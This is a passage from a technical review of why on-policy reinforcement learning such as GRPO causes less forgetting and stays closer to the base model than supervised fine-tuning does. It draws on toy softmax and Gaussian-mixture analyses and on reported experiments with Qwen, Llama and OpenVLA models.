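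All the probability does end up on A. The four pushes always add up to zero, so the sum of the logits and the product of the four $v$'s never change. If A's $v$ stopped at some positive value, B's and C's would be positive too. The fixed product would then bound W's $v$ from above, and W would always keep some probability. But Barzdukas and colleagues prove that W's probability goes to zero. So A's $v$ must fall to zero and its logit must grow without limit, while B's and C's logits stay finite.

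Because the product is fixed, we can also compute the whole path. The table compares this path with SFT on a teacher that always gives C, using the same kind of softmax model. The last column converts the entropy of the correct answers into an effective number of methods, which would be 3 if the policy used A, B and C equally.

| Success rate | Smallest possible $D(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$ | Ordinary policy gradient | SFT on C | Effective number of correct methods under policy gradient |
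|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (base model) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.28 |
| 92% | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.85 | 1.81 |
| 99% | 0.46 | 0.63 | 2.79 | 1.40 |
| 99.9% | 0.50 | 0.79 | 2.97 | 1.16 |
| Limit | 0.51 | 0.92 | 3.00 | 1 |

At 92% success, ordinary policy gradient is close to the minimum KL and far closer to it than SFT on C. Most of the excess KL builds up later, as training removes the last few errors. In this example, on-policy training stays near the base model for as long as most real training runs would last, but it does not converge to the nearest solution.

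In the limit, training on the model's own samples doesn't always end closer to the base model than SFT does. SFT on a teacher that uses the three methods equally leads to a model 0.84 nats from the base, compared with 0.92 for training on the model's own samples. The advantage over SFT comes from avoiding correct answers that are very unlikely under the base model, so most of it disappears when the teacher's answers are fairly likely under that model.

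The final KL exceeds the minimum by the negative logarithm of the top answer's initial share of the probability on correct answers. A's share is two thirds, so the excess is 0.41 nats. If a base model spread its correct answers almost evenly over a hundred methods, with one slightly ahead, the excess would be about 4.6 nats.

### From four answers to a language model

GRPO differs from this idealised gradient in a few ways, most of which don't change the path the model follows. Subtracting the group's mean reward does not change the direction of the average update. Dividing by the standard deviation scales the gradient for each prompt by a single number, so with large groups it changes only how fast the model moves along the path. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the model hasn't changed yet, and Shenfeld and colleagues made only one or two updates per batch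 in their language-model runs.

A language model also chooses token by token, without a separate logit for every complete answer, so the drift towards the most likely method can happen less directly. Suppose the first token selects the method, the base model selects A, B and C in the ratio 8:3:1, and each method then goes wrong 40% of the time. At first the methods are equally reliable, so on average the rewards don't push the first token towards any of them. But the model samples A eight times as often as C, so the gradient removes A's errors eight times as fast. A soon becomes more reliable than C, and policy gradient then begins to favour A at the first token too.

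This assumes that practice with one method doesn't help with the others. In a real network it often would, since checking a sign is much the same skill in all three methods. That would weaken the drift and could also change its direction, as in the example where A and W shared a parameter. The exact softmax result proves that on-policy sampling doesn't by itself guarantee the nearest solution, but it doesn't determine how far any particular language model will move.

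A result from the digit-parity experiment of Shenfeld and colleagues fits the idea that policy gradient stops short of the KL minimum. SFT on labels drawn from the nearest perfectly accurate distribution preserved more of the network's earlier skill than reinforcement learning did. If reinforcement learning had already reached that distribution, the two methods should have preserved about the same amount.

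### Natural policy gradient keeps the proportions

The drift comes from the factor $\pi(y)$ in the logit update, which a known variant of policy gradient, the natural gradient, removes. A natural gradient step maximizes the gain in reward for a given small change in the output distribution, measured by KL divergence, whereas an ordinary step does so for a given change in the parameters. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output distribution is to each combination of parameter changes.

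Chi and colleagues give both updates for softmax policies. For a single choice among answers, with learning rate $\eta$ and advantage $A(y)=R(y)-J$, they are:

| Method | Change in the logit of $y$ | A | B | C | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | $\eta\,\pi(y)\,A(y)$ | +0.16 | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.24 |
| Natural policy gradient | $\eta\,A(y)$ | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.60 |

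The numbers are for the first step at $\eta=1$. Natural policy gradient raises all three correct logits by the same amount, so A, B and C stay in the ratio 8:3:1 throughout training. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that these dynamics follow the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection in evolutionary game theory. In that model, two equally fit types keep the same ratio to each other.

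After training time $t$, natural policy gradient has multiplied the odds of a correct answer by $e^t$:

$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{tR(y)}$$

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta=1/t$. At $t=2$, the policy is the best one for a penalty of $\beta=0.5$, and as $t$ grows it approaches the filtered base model. Although the training includes no penalty, at every moment the policy is the closest to the base model of all policies with the same success rate.

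Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove this for sequential decisions, where an agent moves between a finite number of states and chooses an action in each. They measure distance as the KL divergence between the trained and starting policies' action choices, averaged over the states the trained policy visits. Under continuous-time natural policy gradient, the policy at time $t$ maximises reward minus $1/t$ times this distance. As $t$ goes to infinity, the policy converges to the optimal policy nearest the starting policy. The result holds for graded rewards as well as rewards of 0 and 1.

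So the conclusion that Shenfeld and colleagues wanted does hold for a form of policy gradient, under strict conditions. Müller and Cayci assume exact gradients, infinitely small steps, a separate parameter for every action in every state, and a starting policy that gives every action some probability. The Fisher matrix is another obstacle, because it would have $9\times10^{18}$ entries for a model with 3 billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient separately and does not compute that matrix.

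Natural policy gradient also learns much faster, reaching 99% success in the example at about $t=4$, compared with about $t=60$ for ordinary policy gradient. Because of the factor $\pi(y)$, ordinary policy gradient changes rare answers little, so it learns slowly when the correct answers are rare. Chi and colleagues describe a family of sequential problems in which ordinary softmax policy gradient needs a super-exponential number of steps to get near the optimum.

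### Loss of diversity in trained language models

If ordinary policy gradient concentrates probability on one correct method, language models trained with it should give less varied correct answers. Several research groups have reported this narrowing. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it "path collapse" and describes it as a primary bottleneck of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

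Some narrowing is unavoidable, because a model that stops making mistakes has fewer kinds of answer left. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore defines "correct-solution mode collapse" using only the correct answers, so moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones does not count as collapse. It measures the entropy of the distribution over distinct valid strategies, converts it into an effective number of strategies, and compares that number before and after training. The last column of the earlier table shows this number for strategies A, B and C, and it falls from 2.28 to 1.

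The same separation applies to KL distance:

$$D(\pi\|\pi_0)=J\,D\big(\pi(\cdot|S)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|S)\big)+J\log\frac{J}{J_0}+(1-J)\log\frac{1-J}{1-J_0}$$

This holds for one wrong answer, with $J_0$ as the base model's success rate. As with the forward KL from the base, only the first term depends on the proportions among the correct answers, and the rest comes from the higher success rate. In the example, the first term for ordinary policy gradient is 0.04 nats at 92% success and 0.17 nats at 99%. The total KL distance combines both parts, so a small total doesn't show that a trained model kept its base's variety.

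*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* tests the mechanism in a setting small enough to observe every probability. Lochab, Li and Zhang trained a softmax policy with GRPO on a finite set of outputs, three of them correct. The log-ratio between the most likely correct output and the others grew during training, and nearly all the probability ended up on the output that had been most likely at the start.

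They also started a policy with equal probabilities, where the exact gradient favors no correct output over another. GRPO still collapsed onto one correct output, and sampling noise determined which. By chance, a batch contains a few more samples of one correct output than of another. The update raises that output's probability, so the next batch is likely to contain even more of it.

Small groups make recovery harder. In the four-answer example, a group of 8 samples has a 66% chance of containing no C. With the 64 samples that Shenfeld and colleagues used, the chance is 4% at the start of training. It rises to about 33% once exact policy gradient has reached 99% success and cut C's probability to 1.7%. When a group contains no C, GRPO gives C no direct credit for being correct, while A's logit goes up.

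For language models the evidence is less direct. Most studies measure Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* cites several in which reinforcement learning raised Pass@1 but lowered Pass@k for large $k$. But Pass@k can stay high despite the collapse described here. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time with one method has a nearly perfect Pass@k no matter how many other methods it has lost. The score falls only on harder problems, where the favoured method fails and one of the lost methods would sometimes have worked.

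Lochab and colleagues therefore changed the training objective. Their method, UCPO, adds a penalty for unequal use of the correct answers, which gives larger updates to correct answers to which the model assigns lower probability. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems, without a KL penalty, and tested them on five benchmarks.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
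|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points, while Pass@1 stayed about the same for the two larger models and fell by 2 points for the smallest. Correct answers also became more varied. With UCPO, an average of 21.5% of the mathematical expressions in a correct answer were absent from other correct answers to the same problem, compared with 18.2% with GRPO and 15.4% with a general entropy bonus, which rewards randomness of every kind. These results suggest that GRPO had neglected correct methods that the models could still use. However, they compare two kinds of reinforcement learning, so they don't measure how much variety GRPO removed from the base model. Lochab and colleagues also did not report KL distances.

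More variety wouldn't necessarily bring a model closer to its base either. UCPO aims to use all correct answers equally, while the closest solution keeps the base model's unequal proportions. LAD (Li and Li, 2026) has an aim closer to that solution. According to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, it replaces the usual objective with one that preserves the previous policy's proportions among correct responses. If every update preserved them exactly, the final model would keep the base model's proportions, as it does under natural policy gradient.

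## How do the two objectives move probability between old and new behaviour?

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference in forgetting by asking which of the many correct solutions training reaches. Chen and colleagues instead treat each method as pulling the model towards a target distribution, and track how probability moves from old behaviour to new during training.

### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

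SFT minimises the forward KL, $D(p\|\pi)$, where the target $p$ is the distribution that produced the demonstrations. The SFT loss equals this KL plus the entropy of $p$, which training can't change. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, $D(\pi\|\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy derived earlier.

Chen and colleagues use one symbol for both targets, but in their experiments the targets differ. A larger Llama model wrote the SFT answers, while the reinforcement-learning target comes from the base model. The reverse-KL description also requires a KL penalty, and Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one.

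Forward KL to the target is large if the model almost never gives some answer that the target often gives. Reverse KL is large if the model often gives answers that the target rarely gives, but it stays small if the model leaves out some of the target's answers.

Suppose the target has two peaks, or modes: a bell curve around −3 with 75% of the probability and another around 3.5 with 25%. The model is a single bell curve. Under forward KL, the best fit has the same mean and variance as the whole target. Its centre is at −1.4 and its standard deviation is 3.0, so it covers both modes and the empty gap between them. Under reverse KL, the best fit matches the larger mode and ignores the other, which gives a reverse KL of only $-\ln 0.75=0.29$ nats. Forward KL is therefore called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

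The 2025 experiments found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which is the opposite of what their objectives suggest. If old abilities form one mode and the new task another, the mode-seeking objective of reinforcement learning should move probability to the new mode and abandon the old one, while the mode-covering objective of supervised fine-tuning should keep some probability on both. Chen and colleagues argue that this prediction fails because it is based on a model with a single mode.

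### The Gaussian simulations

They tested this idea with one-dimensional Gaussians. The target was the mixture above, in which the mode at −3 (standard deviation 1) represents prior knowledge and the mode at 3.5 (standard deviation 0.7) represents the new task. For each mode, they measured the share that the model's distribution overlapped, and they trained until the overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9. They minimised forward KL using samples from the new mode only, as SFT does, and reverse KL using the model's own samples.

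When the model was a single curve that started at −3.2, almost on top of the old mode, forward KL preserved slightly more of the overlap with that mode than reverse KL did, as is usually expected. Forward KL stretched the curve across to the new mode and lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old one, while reverse KL lost 0.70.

They then gave the model two curves, with 75% of its probability at −3.5 and 25% at 0.5. Training could change the position, width and weight of each. Forward KL stretched the curve at 0.5 towards the new mode and then moved probability out of the old curve to cover the new data, reducing the overlap with the old mode by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the curve at 0.5 to the new mode and left the old curve largely as it was.

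The two-curve model has a spare curve that can move without disturbing the one covering the old behaviour. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model resembles this model more than the single-curve one because it can produce many kinds of answer. That is plausible for the shape of its output distribution, but a language model may not be able to adjust one kind of answer independently of the others, as the simulation allows.

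The spare component must also start close enough to the new mode. It started 3 units away in the main run, and at distances of 4 to 6 units reverse KL began to forget too. A calculation with the main run's numbers suggests why. The spare component is centred at 0.5, where the old mode contributes 98% of the target's density, so a sample there pulls the component left, away from the new mode. Only samples above about 0.87 pull it right, and these are about 30% of the component's samples. If the component started at −0.5, 4 units from the new mode, the share would fall to 2.5%, leaving few samples to pull it toward the new mode.

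Forward KL also used a higher learning rate in the comparison, 0.15 against 0.01. At 0.01, it forgot less but did not learn the new mode within the 1,000 steps allowed.

The target for reverse KL is less clear. Chen and colleagues describe both objectives as fits to the new mode in their main text, but their appendix gives the whole mixture as the target. If the target were the new mode alone, samples from the old component would incur an average penalty of about 50 nats each, and training would soon remove that component. Reverse KL can keep the old mode only if the target includes it. The single curve, however, starts near a local minimum of the reverse KL to the whole mixture, so with that target it would stay on the old mode and never learn the task. The two simulations therefore probably differ in their targets as well as in their number of modes.

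### When a mixture loses its old mode

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the two-mode picture into theorems. Their model and target are both mixtures:

$$q=w\,q_{\text{old}}+(1-w)\,q_{\text{new}},\qquad p=w^*p_{\text{old}}+(1-w^*)\,p_{\text{new}}$$

$w$ is the share of probability the model gives to old behaviour, and $w^*$ is the share it should keep. The model can forget because $w$ falls ("mass forgetting") or because the component that represents old behaviour moves away from that behaviour ("drift").

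To isolate the loss of weight, they give the model the exact shapes of both modes and let it learn only $w$. SFT on new data then minimises $D(p_{\text{new}}\|q)$. If the modes don't overlap, this equals $-\ln(1-w)$, which is lowest at $w=0$, because any probability on the old mode is probability that the new data could have had. They prove that $w=0$ is the only optimum for any two distinct modes, overlapping or not. In continuous time, the logit of $w$ changes at the rate

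$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{new}}}\big[r_{\text{old}}(y)\big]-w$$

where $r_{\text{old}}(y)$ is the probability, according to the model, that $y$ came from its old component. New data rarely look like old data if the modes are far apart, so the first term is close to zero and $w$ keeps falling.

However, the old mode's weight $w$ falls slowly. Without overlap, it drops from 0.75 to 0.5 after a training time of about 1.8, measured as learning rate times number of steps, to 0.1 after 12, and to 0.01 after 104. The theorem describes the limit of unlimited training, but a short SFT run would keep much of the old mode.

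For reverse KL, they use the whole mixture as the target. The divergence is then zero when the model matches the mixture, so the best model keeps the right share of old behaviour. What remains is drift. If the old component is already correct, the only force on its centre comes from old samples that could be mistaken for new ones. The probability of such a mistake is at most

$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{1-w}{w}}\;e^{-\delta^2/8}$$

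where $\delta$ is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The same bound applies to the model's mixture and to the target's, each with its own weight and distance. For equal weights it is 0.068 at a distance of 4, 0.0056 at 6 and 0.00017 at 8. Well-separated behaviours barely disturb each other.

The bound limits the force only when the old component is exactly right. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that training converges, but only for starting points near the optimum. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover the distant starting points from which training with reverse KL caused forgetting in the simulations.

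### The target matters more than the direction

In these theorems, SFT fits only new data, while reverse KL fits a mixture that already contains the desired amount of old behaviour. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out that the comparison depends on the targets as well as the objectives. This later study shares an author with the mixture analysis. If both objectives have the same target, the contrast in mass forgetting disappears. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan themselves prove that if a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT data comes from the old mode, the best model gives the old mode exactly that fraction of its probability.

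The target mixture is the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning under a specially constructed reward, $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the target density to the base model's density. This reward is positive for old behaviour whenever the base model gives it less probability than the target does. The reward for a new task normally includes no such bonus for old behaviour.

Suppose the base model gives old behaviour 75% of its probability, and the reward is 1 for new behaviour and 0 for old. The optimal policy keeps 52% on old behaviour at $\beta=1$ and 29% at $\beta=0.5$. At $\beta=0.05$, the penalty that Chen and colleagues used in most of their GRPO runs, it keeps less than one part in a hundred million. If the two behaviours compete for the same probability, an ordinary reward with a weak penalty therefore removes the old behaviour almost as completely as SFT on new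 data.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find a similar loss of old behaviour in their analysis of TTT-Discover, a method that trains a model on its own attempts during the search for a solution to one hard problem. If the new mode has higher reward and there is no KL penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the new mode. For overlapping Gaussian modes, a positive penalty keeps the old mode only if it exceeds a threshold. Sampling from the current model is therefore evidently not enough to preserve old behaviour in this setting. They also analyse self-distillation fine-tuning, where the model learns from a copy of itself that is given a demonstration. Under their assumptions, the model converges to the share of old behaviour that the copy retains when given the demonstration.

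Small batches can also miss old behaviour, just as they could miss the rare answer C. If the model gives old behaviour a probability of 1%, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing none. Even with the right target, the update from such a batch resembles an update on new data alone. Giving each sample a 10% chance of being replaced with a stored example of old behaviour cuts the chance of missing it to 0.06%, and reweighting the samples keeps the average gradient the same.

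The mixture model also has a single probability distribution and no prompts. That suits behaviours that compete as answers to the same question, such as a short reply and a long one. But a language model has a separate distribution for every prompt, and most of its earlier abilities concern questions outside the new training data. Training on chemistry questions doesn't directly take probability from correct answers about Python. It can damage those answers only through parameters that both subjects share, whereas the mixture model gives each behaviour its own component. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan extend their results to more than two modes and to a broader family of smooth distributions, but they don't add prompts.

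### Correct demonstrations that cause wrong answers

Liang and colleagues use a model that does include prompts and shared parameters but is simple enough to solve. They ask whether SFT can damage an old skill when every demonstration is correct and the new task follows the same rule as the old one. They suspect that the style of the demonstrations could cause such damage. For example, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are equally correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may strongly prefer one.

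In their model, a prompt is a list of numbers, $x$. The sign of one coordinate, $z$, determines whether the right answer is, say, "yes" or "no". Each answer has $M$ tokens that express it in different styles. A token's score is the inner product of its weight vector with $x$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At test time the model outputs the highest-scoring token. Tasks differ in which tokens the teacher favours and in their average prompt, which shifts only in directions that don't affect the right answer.

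Each token's weights can be split into the average for its meaning and the token's deviation from that average, which represents style. For the same model and prompt, reinforcement learning and SFT change the difference between the two meanings in the same direction, so both learn the rule. The reinforcement learning step equals the SFT step multiplied by the probability the model already gives the correct meaning.

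They treat style differently. Suppose the model starts with no preference among tokens of the same meaning. The exact policy gradient pushes equally probable, equally rewarded tokens by the same amount, so no preference develops. SFT raises the tokens the teacher uses most. Averaged over the new task's prompts, the part of a token's style weights that is unrelated to the rule changes in one step by

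$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\rho(a)-\frac1M\right)\mu$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\rho(a)$ is how often the teacher chooses token $a$ when its meaning is correct, and $\mu$ is the average prompt. SFT has encoded part of the teacher's taste as a response to the kind of prompt on which it saw that taste.

One of their examples has two tokens per meaning and one irrelevant coordinate, which averages 2 in the old task and 3 in the new one. The teacher uses the two "no" tokens equally often, but when the answer is "yes" it chooses the same token 99% of the time. SFT therefore raises that token's weight on the irrelevant coordinate, while the "no" tokens get no boost. On a prompt where "no" is correct but the evidence is weak, the favoured "yes" token can outscore both "no" tokens. For old prompts with an irrelevant coordinate of 2, the boundary between "yes" and "no" is, to first order, at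 $z=-0.14$ instead of 0 after a training time of 0.1. The model gets every such prompt with $z$ between those values wrong.

In the full calculation, SFT started with no errors on either task.

| Training time | Old-task error, SFT | New-task error, SFT | Both errors, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| about 0.8 | 13.4% | 19.4% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1.25% | 1.81% | 0% |

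At Liang and colleagues' learning rate of 0.001, errors peaked after about 800 steps, and the last row shows them after a million. They prove that both errors eventually go to zero if SFT continues with small enough steps on unlimited fresh prompts. The teacher's preference remains, but the evidence for the correct meaning grows until it outweighs it. Their theorem that SFT must make errors covers only a short initial period, the first three steps in this example. The numerical calculation shows the later rise and recovery.

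They also simulated eight tasks in sequence, with 24 coordinates and six tokens per meaning. When they averaged each update over 10,000 fresh prompts, SFT caused forgetting at every learning rate they tried, while reinforcement learning caused none. With only 25 prompts per task, reinforcement learning also produced errors, but fewer than SFT at the same learning rate.

In the 10,000-prompt runs, the gap between the methods vanished either when the teacher had no favourite tokens or when every task's average prompt was zero. A teacher with no favourite tokens divides its correct answers evenly among the available tokens, as does a base model with no style preference. The teacher's demonstrations therefore have the same distribution as the base model's own correct answers, which is the KL-minimal solution. SFT on those demonstrations did no more damage than reinforcement learning, even though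 the model being trained didn't write them.

Reinforcement learning's zero-error result depends on even starting probabilities and an exact gradient. With sampled answers, chance makes some tokens more likely than their equals, and training then favours them, as in the four-answer example. In the simulations, forgetting with sampled answers moved closer to the exact-gradient result as Liang and colleagues raised the number of samples per prompt from 1 to 1,024. Real base models have strong stylistic preferences before training begins, so their starting probabilities would not be even.

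The model also answers with a single token and has one trainable layer on top of fixed features. A deep network changes its features as it learns. It might represent style separately from meaning, which would weaken this interference, or it might entangle the two more. Because all the tasks share one rule, the study isolates the damage that style can cause and leaves out the conflicts that arise when a new task requires different behaviour from an old one.

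## How much closer do on-policy models stay, and which part of the method is responsible?

The theory predicts that policy gradient stays near the base model for most of a practical training run, while SFT moves toward the distribution of its demonstrations, however far that is from the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two on three language tasks and a robot task, with no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning.

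The language tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, which requires the model to write correct calls to other software. SFT and GRPO both started from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct and used the same prompts. DeepSeek R1 produced a correct demonstration for 96% of the mathematics problems, and GPT-4o produced one for every chemistry question.

The robot task used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In a simulator, it learned to pick up a can from any of 100 starting positions. For SFT, another robot model, RT-1, supplied ten successful demonstrations per position. For reinforcement learning, OpenVLA made five attempts per position in each round and learned from its successes and failures using REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method. The earlier skill it might forget was opening and closing drawers.

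A gentler SFT run forgets less but also learns less, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted each one's accuracy on the new task against its accuracy on old tasks. They kept the runs within 2 points of the best available trade-off and fitted a curve to them. The settings they list for the language models allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for GRPO, so SFT had more chances to produce a good run.

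As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed with GRPO but fell with SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop on the old benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their old abilities at moderate accuracy on the new task, but lost them quickly as that accuracy rose further. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off when trained with SFT on chemistry.

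The difference between tasks may come from the teachers. DeepSeek R1 writes long chains of reasoning before its final answer, and a small instruction-following model usually doesn't. R1's demonstrations were therefore probably very unlikely under the base model, which is when SFT has to move the model farthest.

Shenfeld and colleagues also plotted accuracy against KL distance from the base model. In chemistry, on-policy training reached the same accuracy as SFT at a clearly smaller distance. They show this as curves and do not report the size of the gap.

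They do give numbers for a different distance, measured on text unrelated to the new task. They fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to the base model and to trained models with similar new-task accuracy, then checked whether paragraphs with similar internal representations in the base model also had similar ones in each trained model. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the base model, the reinforcement-learning model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. This is separate evidence that SFT had altered more than the model's answers on the new task.

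### Two arbitrary labellings and a near one

Training language models hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy version of the problem. A small neural network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct.

They first trained the network on 500 digit images, each with a random label of the right parity, and on 500 images of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and used clothing recognition to measure forgetting. GRPO rewarded any digit of the right parity. SFT used one of three labellings:

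- 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit
- 0 or 4 at random for even digits, and 1 or 5 for odd ones
- labels drawn from the KL-minimal distribution, which keeps the base network's own proportions among the correct digits

Each method produced about 500 results, from 15 learning rates, two schedules, two training lengths and checkpoints during training. GRPO reached high accuracy with much smaller KL shifts than SFT on the arbitrary labels did. As in the chemistry experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues show the distances only as curves, but we can roughly calculate from the design where each labelling leads the model.

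Suppose the base network learned from random labels to give each of the five correct digits a probability of 0.2. The second column below gives the distance for a network that has learned its labels perfectly. The third gives the distance for a network that still gives 5% of its probability to the remaining correct digits.

| Labels for even digits | $D(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$, labels fully learned | $D(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$, 5% left on other even digits |
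|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.61 | 1.91 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.92 | 1.14 |
| All five equally | 0 | 0 |

All three networks have perfect accuracy. A single fixed label puts SFT as far from a uniform base network as any correct labelling can, measured by $D(\pi\|\pi_0)$. Equal starting probabilities are the easiest case for policy gradient, because the exact gradient reinforces likelier correct answers more, and here none is likelier than the others. The experiment therefore compares SFT near its worst with policy gradient near its best. It shows that SFT can move much farther from the base network for the same accuracy, but not how much farther it typically moves.

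### Llama and Qwen models

Chen and colleagues used more language models and reported more numbers. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting on the two tasks left out of training, a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks, so two of the five scores in the average drop measure safety.

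The SFT models learned from filtered, correct answers generated by the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The GRPO models generated five answers per prompt at every step. Each cell below gives the gain on the target task, followed by the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and target task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
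| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO never lost more than 3.4 points, while SFT lost between 5.6 and 38.5. On IFEval, SFT also gained more than GRPO, which may explain part of its larger drop. This can't explain SFT's larger drop on Countdown, where GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT on both models and lost nothing.

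SFT also damaged the models' ordinary conversation, while reinforcement learning changed it little. Chen and colleagues tested the same models on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's reply to GPT-4's. Llama's win rate was 41.6% before training. After Countdown training, it was 42.0% with reinforcement learning and 0.0% with SFT. Qwen's fell from 36.5% to 34.6% with reinforcement learning and to 0.4% with SFT. The SFT models probably carried the format of Countdown's number puzzles into their other replies, although the win rates alone aren't enough to confirm this.

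For two smaller models, Chen and colleagues estimated $D(\pi_0\|\pi)$ from 100 test examples per task.

| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | 61.1 | 48.4 | 1,254.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO | 2.6 | 4.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SFT | 47.8 | 9.2 | 846.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5 | 0.4 | 34.9 |

The SFT models ended 12 to 32 times as far from the base model as the GRPO models. The values are large apparently because they are sums over whole answers. Answer lengths differ between tasks, so the columns are hard to compare.

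The ratios overstate the effect of on-policy sampling alone, because these GRPO runs also had a KL penalty, with $\beta=0.05$. In Chen and colleagues' stated objective, each nat of $D(\pi\|\pi_0)$ subtracts 0.05 from the reward, which can't exceed 1. Any policy more than 20 nats away therefore scores worse than the untrained base model, however accurate it is. SFT had no such limit. (The GRPO models exceed 20 nats on Countdown, but that distance is $D(\pi_0\|\pi)$.) The GRPO and SFT models also weren't compared at equal accuracy. These are the most concrete distances available, but Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty are better evidence about the cause of the gap.

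### On-policy answers or negative examples?

GRPO and SFT differ in two ways. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen on the chemistry task with four methods, one for each combination.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model writes the answers | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Other models write the answers | SFT | SimPO |

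1–0 REINFORCE gives correct answers a weight of 1 and ignores wrong ones. SimPO takes a correct answer $y_w$ and a wrong answer $y_l$ to the same question, both from outside the model, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-1\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct answer becomes likelier relative to the wrong one. Shenfeld and colleagues had first tried simply raising the probability of correct answers and lowering that of wrong ones, but training was unstable.

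1–0 REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 REINFORCE and GRPO, kept more of the earlier abilities than SimPO and SFT did, and reached a given accuracy at a smaller KL distance from the base model. Using negative examples made little difference.

The agreement between GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE is expected mathematically. In the quadratic-equation example, 1–0 REINFORCE makes no update when the model samples the wrong answer W. When the model samples a correct answer, which happens 60% of the time, the softmax lowers W's logit by W's own probability, 0.40. W's logit therefore falls by 0.24 on average, the same as in ordinary policy gradient with a baseline. Subtracting the average reward only makes the updates less noisy, and with 64 samples per question there was less noise to remove.

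The more informative comparison is therefore between SFT and SimPO, because wrong answers do change SimPO's average update. However, SimPO gives a pair less weight as the gap between the two log-probabilities grows. The pair gets half its maximum weight at a gap of 1 nat and less than 1% at 6 nats. GRPO doesn't reduce the weight in this way, so SimPO isn't exactly GRPO with someone else's answers. The test also covers only one task and one 3-billion-parameter model. Still, if negative examples were the reason GRPO stayed close to its base model, SimPO should have done noticeably better than SFT.

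But in on-policy training, the model being trained writes the answers, and fresh answers replace the old ones as it changes. The four-way test changes both of these properties together. Refreshing the answers seems to matter too, since Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT, which trains on the base model's own answers without refreshing them, also moved models much farther than GRPO did.

### The KL penalty and the baseline

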